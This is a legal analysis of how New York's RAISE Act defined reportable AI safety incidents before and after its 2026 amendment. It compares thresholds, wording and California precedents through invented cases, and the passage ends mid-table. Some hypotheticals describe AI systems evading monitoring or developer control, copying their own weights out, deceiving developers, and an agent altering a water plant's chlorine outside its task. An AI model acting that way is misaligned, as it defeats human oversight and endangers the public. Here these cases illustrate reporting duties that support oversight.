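# What counts as a safety incident under New York's RAISE Act, before and after its amendment

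## The RAISE Act and its two texts

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It requires the companies that build these models to publish how they manage the risk of mass harm and to report certain dangerous events to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 as Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. California and Illinois have enacted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, examines all three. California's law, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

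New York's RAISE Act has two versions. The legislature passed the original text in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the promise that lawmakers would rewrite it. The amended text became law in March 2026. The two texts have different definitions of the safety incidents a company must report, and an event can meet one definition but not the other.

### Whom the law addresses

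The duties fall on developers, not on people or businesses that only use a model. Under the amended text, a frontier developer is anyone, in practice a company, who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Every frontier developer must report incidents. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. It must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses in-house, and register.

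OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird, working from the original text, also counted Google, Microsoft and Meta. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a condition that a service sold online can easily meet. It exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

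Under the amended text, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. "General-purpose" means that the developer trained the model on broad data and designed it for many kinds of task, so a program built only to forecast the weather would presumably fall outside the definition, however long its training. Later rounds of training also count towards the total, which could put a model over the threshold even if the first round stayed below it, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Cooley.

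Under the original text, training had to pass the same 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing. The definition also covered smaller models that a developer had made by knowledge distillation, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended text drops both the cost test and the rule on distillation.

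Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Most leading companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send in requests, which the company can monitor or refuse. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, without that monitoring, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Both texts therefore mention weights in the list of reportable events, and they define the term in nearly the same words.

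### Why a reporting law needs a definition

A company that serves a model to millions of people sees faults, misuse and odd behaviour every day. The definition of a safety incident has to be clear enough for the company's staff to know which of these to report, and for the state's lawyers to prove later that the company withheld one. A bare duty to report "dangerous events" would make both difficult. Once an event meets the definition, the developer has 72 hours to report it. Under the amended text, a large frontier developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for each later violation.

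The definition also limits what the state will learn. Under either text, the developer first judges whether an incident qualifies, since its report must explain why it does. If the developer concludes that an event falls outside the definition, the Act does not require a report. The amended text lets members of the public file reports, but outsiders will seldom know about a break-in on a company's servers or what a model did during internal use.

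According to the findings at the start of the amending bill, New York State Senate bill S8828, prompt reports are meant to keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The two texts differ on whether an event becomes reportable when it reveals a danger or only after the danger has hurt someone, which largely determines how early a report arrives.

### The two definitions side by side

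The reportable event is a "safety incident" in the original text, which lawmakers passed as the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and a "critical safety incident" in the amended text. The words that matter most in each are these:

| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | Safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Core words | "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" |
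| Scale of harm in the background | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |

Each quotation is the core of a longer definition. The original text also counted any known case of critical harm, its term for the mass harm in the last row, as a safety incident. It listed other kinds of event, such as theft of model weights or unauthorized use of a model, that were reportable if they gave evidence that critical harm had become more likely, a requirement this report calls the evidence condition.

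The amended text lists four kinds of incident. Two of them, loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights, count only if they result in death or bodily injury (the "injury condition"). Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The remaining one, a model deceiving its developer, can count before anyone is harmed.

Suppose a criminal group copies a frontier model's weights and the developer finds out before anyone has used the copy. Under the original text, the developer would have to decide whether the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. For a model able to help with biological weapons, it might well be. Under the amended text, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has died or been injured.

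### How one Act came to have two texts

By custom, a New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill but does not want to veto it can offer to sign it if the legislature promises to pass agreed changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, gives a hypothetical example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, the governor signs on condition that the limit will be $12,000, and lawmakers pass a bill with the $12,000 limit in the next session. The legal limit is $2,000 until the governor signs that second bill.

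The promise is not legally binding, although Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that had ever failed. Chapter amendments can make small corrections or reverse the purpose of the original bill. The changes to the RAISE Act were large. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a rewrite based on California's law, with some stronger terms that legislators negotiated. Hochul's approval memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), sets out the agreement and ends, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

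| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the original text (S6953-B/A6453-B) |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the original text |
| 19 March 2026 | The original text reaches its effective date, 90 days after signing |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs S8828, which replaces the original text |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended text takes effect |

The original text was nominally in force for eight days, from 19 March 2026 until 27 March, when S8828 moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The amended article replaces the original on that date. No New York duty to report AI incidents has therefore been in force since 27 March 2026. Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026), an online copy of one section of the original text, still carries the note "Effective March 19, 2026".

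The state has begun to prepare for the new date. The Department of Financial Services has set up an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will receive the incident reports. DIGIT opened registration for large developers in November 2026. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

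### Many summaries describe the wrong text

An online search for the RAISE Act is likely to turn up pages that present the original definition as current law. Most of these pages were accurate, or reasonable guesses, when they were written. In early 2026, Alston & Bird described the Act as the governor had signed it, with safety incidents, a threshold of 100 people and an effective date of 19 March 2026, all of which are now out of date.

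Other lawyers tried to describe the amended version before they could read it. The text of a chapter amendment becomes public only when a legislator introduces the bill, which happened on 6 January 2026. Hochul's approval message of December 2025, quoted at length in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), already used the term "critical safety incidents", which the bill on her desk did not define. On 2 January, the law firm Jones Walker published *New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) as a guide to the final version. It includes the changes that had been announced, namely the $500 million revenue test, the lower penalties and the new office, but it gives the old definition of an incident, with the old figure of 100.

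Databases that track bills by number can keep showing the original text after an amendment has replaced it, because a chapter amendment has its own bill number. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, in the AI law collection AGORA, gives the full original text with the label "Enacted 2025-12-19". The tracker Digital Policy Alert has two entries. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists the original text as in force since 19 March 2026, while *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended duties and the 2027 date.

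An earlier draft of the bill adds to the confusion. New York gives each revised printing of a bill a new letter, and the legislature passed the B print. The A print, which the New York State Senate also keeps online, required yearly independent audits and protected employees who raise concerns. Neither rule is in the B print, yet both Cooley and National Law Review attribute them to the law that Hochul signed. The A print's definition of a safety incident also lacks the B print's clause on known cases of critical harm.

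The first sign of which text a summary follows is the number of people in New York's threshold, which is 100 or more in the original text and more than 50 in the amended one. Summaries that compare the states often cite California's threshold, which is also more than 50, so that figure shows which text a summary follows only if it is given for New York. National Law Review, for example, gives California's threshold as more than 50 but New York's as 100, the figure from the original text.

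The other sign is the name of the event, which is "safety incident" in the original text and "critical safety incident" in the amended one. The name is less reliable on its own because writers shorten it. The law firm Davis Polk, for example, writes in its account of the final version that developers must "report safety incidents". Where the name and the number disagree, the number is the better guide. The penalties and the name of the supervising office are poor guides because summaries from the weeks after the signing often combine the new ones with the old definition. An effective date can also mislead. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, which is in neither text.

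The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes the right text but misplaces a phrase. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, those words qualify the deception incident, not evading control. The source for exact wording is the official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), where Article 44-B is marked "Effective January 1, 2027".

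## The scale of harm behind each definition

Each definition of an incident depends on a second term that sets the scale of harm. That term is "critical harm" in the original text and "catastrophic risk" in the amended text, where it appears in two of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The most visible difference is the threshold, which falls from 100 people to 50, but the two terms also cover different kinds of attack and tie the harm to the developer differently.

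### Critical harm

In the New York State Senate's B print, the text that both houses passed, critical harm requires at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". Deaths and serious injuries presumably count together, so 60 of one and 40 of the other would meet the threshold. The text does not define a serious injury or require all the harm to come from one event.

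The developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Enabling covers a company whose model gave an attacker needed help, even if the company did not intend the harm. Storage is probably included because thieves can copy a model from badly guarded servers. The earlier A print also listed the "creation" of a model. Without that word, harm from a model still in training is harder to fit into the definition.

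Harm on this scale counts only if it comes about through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a person did the same thing. The crime must be one under New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the soliciting or aiding of such a crime.

For the second route, the B print also requires the model to act "with no meaningful human intervention". The wording in the New York State Senate's A print is "limited human intervention". If a hacker chooses the targets and a model does everything else, the hacker's part is limited but probably still meaningful, so the attack would meet the A print's wording but not the B print's.

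These crimes depend on a state of mind, which it is doubtful that an AI model has. The drafters avoided the problem by comparing the model with a human who behaves the same way. The definition describes a kind of harm and does not make anyone liable for the crime itself. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause blog post on the bill, read more into the comparison, taking it as a sign that lawmakers did not want companies to escape liability on the grounds that software has no intent.

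A further rule applies when a person stands between the model and the victims, as in most attacks with a weapon. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a nerve agent and kills 150 people. Under the original text, the deaths result from the developer's activities only if all of these conditions hold:

- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the deaths.
- The terrorist's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
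- Better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The word "probable" makes the standard hard to meet. A company with hundreds of millions of users may expect one of them to attempt an attack some day and still deny that the attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model. The A print required only that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

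Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, took the conditions together to mean "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". That is awkward in a reporting law, because a developer reporting the nerve agent attack as critical harm would have had to explain why the attack qualified, and so concede that the developer could reasonably have prevented the deaths. It could have avoided this only by relying on the evidence condition instead.

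### Catastrophic risk

In the amended text, New York State Senate bill S8828, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that over 50 people will die or suffer serious injuries, or that property damage or loss will exceed $1 billion. All of the harm must arise from "a single incident".

The definition is the same as California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California also added the figure of 50 late in the process. It appears in *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The draft before the committee in July still had a threshold of more than 100 people and the phrase "rights in money or property", which is also in New York's original text.

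The developer's part in the harm can be smaller under the amended text than under the original. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, and the text has no separate rule on intervening human actors. In the nerve agent example, the company would not have to ask whether the attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model, or whether a better design would have stopped it. Because the definition includes "development", it also covers accidents during training.

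The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

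The original text has no counterpart to "expert-level". The California committee's analysis explains the idea by saying that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen. The committee was following the state's expert working group, which recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible.

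The amended list of crimes is much shorter than the original, which covered every penal law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It omits arson, for example. The amended wording on human involvement is also stricter. A criminal who watches a model at work, ready to stop it, is arguably supervising it without intervening. The attack would then fall outside the amended list, though the original wording might still cover it.

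The amended text adds evading control, which requires neither a weapon nor a crime. If a model that manages part of a power grid ignored an order to stop and caused a blackout that killed 120 people, the evasion would be enough under the amended text, while the original text would have required comparing the model's conduct to a crime.

Three exclusions narrow the definition. The first covers risks from information that the public can already find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", so long as the other source is not itself a general-purpose AI model. A library textbook would therefore qualify as a source, unlike another company's chatbot. Scattered papers are a harder case, because a model that combines forty of them into one set of instructions has arguably produced something in a new form. The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover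 lawful military use. The third is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially, but this adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

A separate section of the Act provides that a loss in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as damage to or loss of property. The rule matters because the amended text defines property as "tangible or intangible", and shares are intangible property. According to the California committee, the equity rule and the exclusions were among the changes made to SB 53 in response to its opponents.

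### Cases with numbers

The table applies both scales to invented cases. Each case assumes that the developer's link to the harm is strong enough and, unless otherwise noted, that both texts cover how the harm came about.

| Harm | Critical harm (original text)? | On the scale of a catastrophic risk (amended text)? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people die in one attack with a biological weapon | No, fewer than 100 | Yes, more than 50 |
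| One attack seriously injures 100 people and kills nobody | Yes, exactly enough | Yes |
| Four separate attacks seriously injure 25 people each | Probably, since the text has no single-incident rule | No, unless the four count as one incident |
| A model acting alone steals $1.2 billion in one operation | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals direct a model step by step in stealing $1.2 billion | No, because of the human intervention | No, for the same reason |
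| A model's cyberattack does $300 million of damage, and the victim's shares lose $5 billion in value | Uncertain | No, because lost equity value does not count |

The difference between 100 and 50 changes the result only for the 60 deaths. The two thefts show that who is in charge can matter more than the sum stolen. A gang's theft falls outside both definitions if the gang makes the important decisions itself, however skilfully it uses a model as a tool. This is a large gap in both definitions, because people direct most computer crime today. A theft in which the gang let the model choose its own victims and methods would come closer to meeting both.

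It is unclear whether the fall in share value counts as damage under the original text, which has no rule on equity. A lawyer for the state could argue that the shareholders had lost $5 billion in "rights in money or property". The company could answer that the shareholders still hold the same shares with the same rights, and that a lower price is not damage to a right. The amended text excludes the fall in share value, so only the $300 million of direct damage counts.

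### A harm and a risk

A company determines whether critical harm has occurred by counting the victims or adding up the losses and then looking at the cause. A catastrophic risk, however, is a possibility that can exist for years without hurting anyone. A model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, for example, might pose such a risk from the day of its release. The amended text therefore lists "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as a reportable event, rather than the risk alone.

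Under this wording, a catastrophic risk can materialize only if it already existed, and the definition includes only risks that were foreseeable and material. If a model contributed to 60 deaths in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the developer could argue that there had been no catastrophic risk to materialize. That argument would be hard to win for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, because large developers must publish plans for managing these dangers. The original text required foreseeability only where an intervening person had done the harm.

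### An attack that falls short

The amended definition is harder to apply when a catastrophic risk leads to a smaller harm. Suppose a group uses expert-level help from a frontier model to make a nerve agent, then releases it in a crowded station, intending to kill hundreds. The agent disperses badly, killing ten people and making a few more ill. The amended text does not settle whether this is the materialization of a catastrophic risk.

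On the narrow reading, an attack that kills ten people does not qualify. The definition describes a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and a risk materializes when its result comes about. The California committee's summary of its bill gives this reading some support, since it describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A developer could also argue that lawmakers deliberately chose a high threshold, which would have little effect if an attack with far fewer victims also qualified.

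On the wide reading, the risk was the danger that someone would use the model to make and release a weapon capable of mass killing. That danger became real in the station. The ten deaths are harm that resulted from it, and the clause on materialization mentions "harm" without giving a number. The threshold still matters on this reading because it separates an attack that could foreseeably have killed more than 50 people from one that could have killed only a handful.

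The purpose of the law also favours the wide reading. The committee wrote that reporting should allow the authorities to deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Its example of a critical incident was a developer's discovery that its model had "helped develop a bioweapon", with no mention of victims. This example is limited evidence, because the clause requires harm and an unused weapon has not yet caused any. But it does suggest that the committee was not thinking of a threshold of more than 50 victims. New York's findings, which refer to "emerging risks", also support the wide reading, although they are too general to decide the matter.

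The committee's analysis also lists, among the late changes to SB 53, limiting certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". This is evidence that a plot the police stop in time need not be reported. It doesn't support the narrow reading, because ten deaths are actual harm and the passage has no bearing on how many victims an attack must have.

Summaries by lawyers and academics do not settle whether the harm must reach the threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) paraphrases California's identical clause as harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, without the word "materialization". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* uses the phrase "realization of catastrophic risk".

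The wide reading seems better, mainly because the word "harm" is unqualified. It is also easier to apply in time. Three days after an attack, a developer may know that its model helped the attackers but not how many of the injured will die or how serious the injuries are. On the narrow reading, its duty to report could depend on how badly a fifty-first person was hurt.

The choice of reading matters most when outsiders misuse a model through its ordinary service. In the station attack, nobody stole the model's weights and the developer did not lose control of the model, so the deaths do not meet the injury condition for either kind of incident. If the narrow reading is right, the developer would probably not have to report the attack to New York. Under the original text, the ten deaths would have fallen far short of critical harm, and the developer would have had to consider the evidence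 condition.

DIGIT could settle the point by rule, since Morrison Foerster describes its rulemaking power as broad. Until it does, a large developer in doubt has good reason to report, because it risks a penalty if it doesn't, while the amended text sets no penalty for an unnecessary report made reasonably and in good faith.

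## The original definition: known harm, or evidence of increased risk

The original text defines a safety incident in one long sentence. In the New York State Assembly's B print, an event can meet the definition in two ways. Either it is "a known incidence of critical harm", or it is an incident of a listed kind that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The listed kinds are:

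- a model acting autonomously, "other than at the request of a user"
- any of six events involving a frontier model's weights: theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release, malicious use, unauthorized access or escape
- "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", including those that limit "the ability to modify a frontier model"
- "unauthorized use of a frontier model"

An event that fits none of these kinds is not a safety incident, however alarming it is, unless critical harm has already happened. Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. This would be strong evidence of increased risk, but the developer would not have had to report it, because the model did what the testers requested, its weights stayed where they were, no control failed, and the testers had permission to use it. The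 original text dealt with this danger separately, by forbidding developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Two law firms' summaries are inaccurate on this point. Jones Walker's guide introduces the four kinds with "such as", as if they were examples. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) leaves them out and defines a safety incident as either known critical harm or any incident that meets the evidence condition. Under either summary, the test result would seem reportable.

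### Known critical harm

Critical harm needed no further evidence to count as a safety incident and did not have to fit the list. If a frontier model had helped someone kill 100 people with a chemical weapon, and the developer had contributed enough to the deaths, the developer would have had to report it even if every safeguard had worked as designed.

Lawmakers added this clause in the Senate's B print. According to the bill history in Open States' *S 6953* (2025), that print dates from 9 June 2025, three days before both houses passed the bill. The first Senate print, of 27 March, and the New York State Senate's A print, of 3 June, have only the list and the evidence condition. A separate Open States (2025) entry shows that the Assembly issued its A print on 16 May and its B print on 9 June.

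Without the known-harm clause, a developer could have argued that the worst outcome, a deadly attack carried out with its model's help, was not a safety incident. If the attacker was an ordinary customer whose disguised requests got past filters that were working normally, it would be unclear which of the four kinds of incident applied. Deaths that have already happened are also not obviously evidence of an *increased* risk. A developer that had always put the chance of such an attack at one in a thousand could say that the attack had not changed its estimate. The B print gives no reason for adding the clause, but the clause rules out both arguments.

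Mowshowitz thought this part of the definition was clear. It mostly is, though "incidence" normally means how often something happens, and the drafters presumably meant "instance". "Known" is a little less clear. It probably means known to the developer, but a developer may have good reason to suspect that its model played a part in an attack without being sure. The B print's reporting duty extends to a reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred, which fits poorly with a requirement that the incident be known. In practice, the developer could rely on the evidence condition, which a well-founded suspicion would often meet if the event fitted the list.

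### Raising the risk or revealing it

Theft of a model's weights can make mass harm more likely, because people who may misuse the model now have it. Other events only reveal a danger that already existed. For example, a developer might discover that a model it uses for in-house programming has been switching off its monitoring software. The discovery shows that the model is more dangerous than the developer had thought, although the danger itself has not increased.

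The evidence condition covers both events. An incident has to provide evidence of an increased risk, but it does not have to have caused the increase. SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 California bill from which New York took most of the wording, was stricter because it required an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk".

An event can be evidence of a risk it did not create, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before the discovery, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is the kind that evades monitoring. If it is, the chance of critical harm within a year is 1 in 1,000. If it isn't, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The overall estimate of the risk is therefore about 6 in 100,000.

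Then staff find the monitor switched off. An ordinary software fault could explain this, but the finding is 20 times as likely if the model evades monitoring as if it does not. The probability that the model evades monitoring therefore rises from 5% to about 51%. The estimated probability of critical harm rises to about 52 in 100,000, nearly nine times what it was, even though the model itself has not changed.

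The discovery is evidence that the risk went up earlier, probably when the developer trained the model or put it into use. This answers a developer's possible objection that the estimate of the risk has gone up but the risk has not.

The bill's Senate sponsor seems to have read it the same way. On the day the bill passed, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, gave two examples of incidents that companies would have to disclose: a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model, and a dangerous model that "is behaving in a dangerous way". Dangerous behaviour will often reveal a risk without adding to it. Mowshowitz also described the condition in terms of what the developer learns, so that an incident is reportable when something in the safety protocols goes wrong "in a way that makes you more worried about risk".

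### The baseline

The original text sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is a world without the model, the condition excludes very little, because any highly capable model arguably increases the risk of mass harm by existing, and almost any misuse of it would be evidence of that. If the baseline is the true level of risk just before the incident, which nobody can measure, thefts would count but most discoveries would not.

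The developer's most recent assessment is a better baseline. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol with a detailed testing procedure, and to keep a record of the tests and their results. An incident would be evidence of an increased risk if it showed that the model was more dangerous, or its safeguards weaker, than the developer's records indicated, and an investigator could check this from documents.

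Under this baseline, a developer that had acknowledged in writing that a skilled attacker could break its safeguards might have nothing to report when one did, while a competitor that had expressed more confidence in its safeguards would have to report the same event.

The baseline for judging increased risk also changes as the developer learns more. The first time a user tricks a model into explaining how to grow a pathogen, the developer learns that its safeguards can be bypassed. If forty more users succeed with the same trick before the developer can fix it, the later cases may add little evidence about the safeguards. They could still be evidence that more people are looking for such help, so the developer could not safely ignore them.

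### The size of the increase

The evidence condition sets no minimum increase in risk. Read literally, it would cover an incident showing that the yearly chance of critical harm was 61 in a million rather than 60. Elsewhere, the B print uses the word "materially" to exclude small effects, such as when it refers to harm that a developer has "materially enabled". The New York State Senate's amending bill also uses the word for deception by a model, which counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer for the state could argue that lawmakers left the word out of the evidence condition on purpose.

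The sponsors, however, described the duty more narrowly than they drafted it. Alex Bores, who introduced the bill in the Assembly, wrote in a memo that developers should "disclose major security incidents". *The RAISE Act* (2025), an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, quotes the memo. Gounardes's press release refers to "serious incidents". Neither "major" nor "serious" is in the definition, but a court might rely on the sponsors' descriptions to disregard trivial increases in risk, which would also be hard to show.

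### What "demonstrable" adds

Something is demonstrable if a person can show it to others. A log of a model deleting its own records might be enough, but an engineer's unease about the model would not. The incident has to provide evidence that the developer can point to, but the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive and may leave real doubt about whether the risk has increased. In the example of the disabled monitor, the logs are demonstrable evidence even though there is still a 49% chance of an innocent explanation.

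In California's bill, the adverb "demonstrably" modified "increases", so someone had to be able to show the increase itself. New York's version applies the adjective "demonstrable" to "evidence", which lowers the standard considerably. After a theft, a developer can quickly show that the thieves have a model capable of helping with weapons, but it may never be able to show that an attack has become more likely, because that depends on who the thieves are and what they want.

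### Who judges

The developer is the first to decide whether an incident provides demonstrable evidence of increased risk, but the standard is objective. A developer could not avoid the duty to report just because it was not worried by an event that would alarm most experts. Mowshowitz's paraphrase, which refers to being more worried, is therefore looser than the text.

If a developer did not report an event, the attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, and a court would decide whether the event had met the condition. The B print gave no agency the power to settle the condition's meaning by rule, so developers would have had no official guidance until somebody brought a case. By then, the judge might know what had happened after the event. If thieves had used stolen weights in an attack, it would be hard to persuade anyone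 that the theft had not been evidence of increased risk when it happened.

### Only the risk of critical harm counts

Evidence counts under this definition only if it shows an increased risk of critical harm, as the Act defines that term. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to write software that locks up hospitals' billing systems, and directs the model at every step. The gang's success is good evidence that similar attacks will follow, but it is not, on its own, evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Unless a weapon of mass destruction is involved, critical harm requires a model to act with no meaningful human intervention.

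Harm inflicted by a person who stands between the model and the victims counts as critical harm only if, among other things, better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. This has an odd effect if a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights by a method that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. The developer could argue that nothing the thieves do with the model can be critical harm as the Act defines it, so the theft does not increase the risk of critical harm.

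This argument would excuse developers from reporting thefts by the most capable attackers, which the state would particularly want to know about. The wording leaves room for the argument, but a court would probably resist it, perhaps by finding that the developer could have made the model less dangerous if stolen.

### A model acting on its own

The B print does not define "autonomously" or "user". Many customers now use models as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without asking for approval of each one. Someone who tells an agent to repair software has not asked it to open each file, so a very literal reading would make ordinary agent work "behavior other than at the request of a user". The phrase more naturally means behaviour outside the task.

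As an example of an event that qualifies, suppose a utility company asks a model to look for errors in its billing software. The model finds a connection to the controls of a water treatment plant and changes the amount of chlorine. An operator notices and corrects the setting before any water leaves the plant. Nobody is harmed, but the logs record a model tampering with a city's drinking water without any human involvement. If a person did that, it would very likely be a crime, and if the operator had not noticed, it could have injured hundreds of people.

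Suppose an agent told to book a flight also books a hotel that the customer did not want. This too is autonomous behaviour that no user requested, but it has no bearing on mass harm, so the evidence condition excludes it.

A model that follows a terrorist's instructions is acting at a user's request, so it does not fit this kind of incident. Such a case would be reportable before anyone is hurt only if it counted as a failure of controls or as unauthorized use.

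### Weights that leave the developer's control

The entry on weights covers several events. An employee could inadvertently release the weights by uploading them to a public website, and an insider with authorized access could use them maliciously. "Escape" presumably refers to a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, since the entry already covers theft by people.

The sale of a copy of a model's weights by an engineer to a stranger would clearly meet the definition if the developer's tests had shown that the model, with its safeguards removed, could give real help with a biological weapon. This would be true even if the buyer had not yet run the model.

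By contrast, suppose an engineer's permission to open the weights expires at midnight, and at nine the next morning the engineer opens them on the company's own server to run a scheduled test. This is literally unauthorized access, but the logs show that no copy left the building, and the expired permission is not evidence that mass harm has become more likely.

Harder cases lie in between. If thieves take an encrypted copy of the weights without the key, they cannot run the model, so the theft hardly raises the risk. But it shows that they could reach the developer's most sensitive files, so the developer should probably report it under the broader reading of the evidence condition. If thieves steal a model no better than one anybody can download for free, the theft gives little new ability to anyone, but the break-in might still show that the developer's other models are at risk.

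### Failed controls

Technical controls include the filters that stop a model from answering certain questions. Administrative controls are rules for staff, such as requiring two managers to approve a change to a model's safeguards. The text specifically mentions controls on modifying a model, no doubt because further training can remove its safeguards. The Act does not define "critical failure", but it probably means that the control did not serve its purpose, rather than that it worked slowly or had a minor fault.

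Suppose a faulty update disables the filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, and logs show that the model answered several such requests in full before anyone noticed. This is a safety incident under the original text even if the developer never learns who made the requests. If the update had instead disabled a filter that stops the model from reproducing song lyrics, the control would have failed just as completely, but the failure would not be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

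Many systems have more than one layer of protection, so a second filter might catch every request that the nerve agent filter misses. No dangerous answer would get out, but the developer would learn that one of its two defences is less reliable than it believed, and that both could fail together. If its earlier assessment had relied on both filters, this would arguably be evidence of increased risk.

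### Unauthorized use

The text does not specify whose permission a user needs. Presumably it is the developer's, which customers obtain by opening an account and accepting the terms of use. Anyone who breaks the terms or borrows an account may then be an unauthorized user.

If a stranger takes over a university's account and spends three weeks getting a model's help with growing a lethal bacterium, and the developer discovers the conversations, they would meet the evidence condition because they show that the model gives such help and that someone wants it. A customer who lends a password to a relative planning a holiday has also allowed unauthorized use of a frontier model, but the conversations about hotels and beaches are evidence only that a rule was broken.

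### The wording's origin in SB 1047

The listed kinds of incident come almost word for word from the definition of "artificial intelligence safety incident" in SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2024). MultiState describes Bores's bill as "inspired by" SB 1047.

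California's drafters began with the same four kinds of incident but no general requirement for evidence of risk. The 8 April 2024 print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) sets a separate limit for each kind. Autonomous behaviour had to be "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". Unauthorized use counted only if it involved a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that would make mass harm significantly easier to cause. A theft of weights was reportable without any evidence of risk, unless the developer had formally determined that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

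By 5 June, a later print from the California Legislature covered autonomous behaviour only if it "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used". The print still applied no such test to thefts of weights or failures of controls, and it kept the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities under a new name.

The general condition appears in an 18 June analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which sets out the bill with the committee's proposed changes. Those changes removed the exemption and limited the definition to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The two changes may well be connected, since removing the exemption alone would have made every leak of a harmless model's weights reportable.

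| Date | Text | Limits on the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | SB 1047 | Separate limits for each kind |
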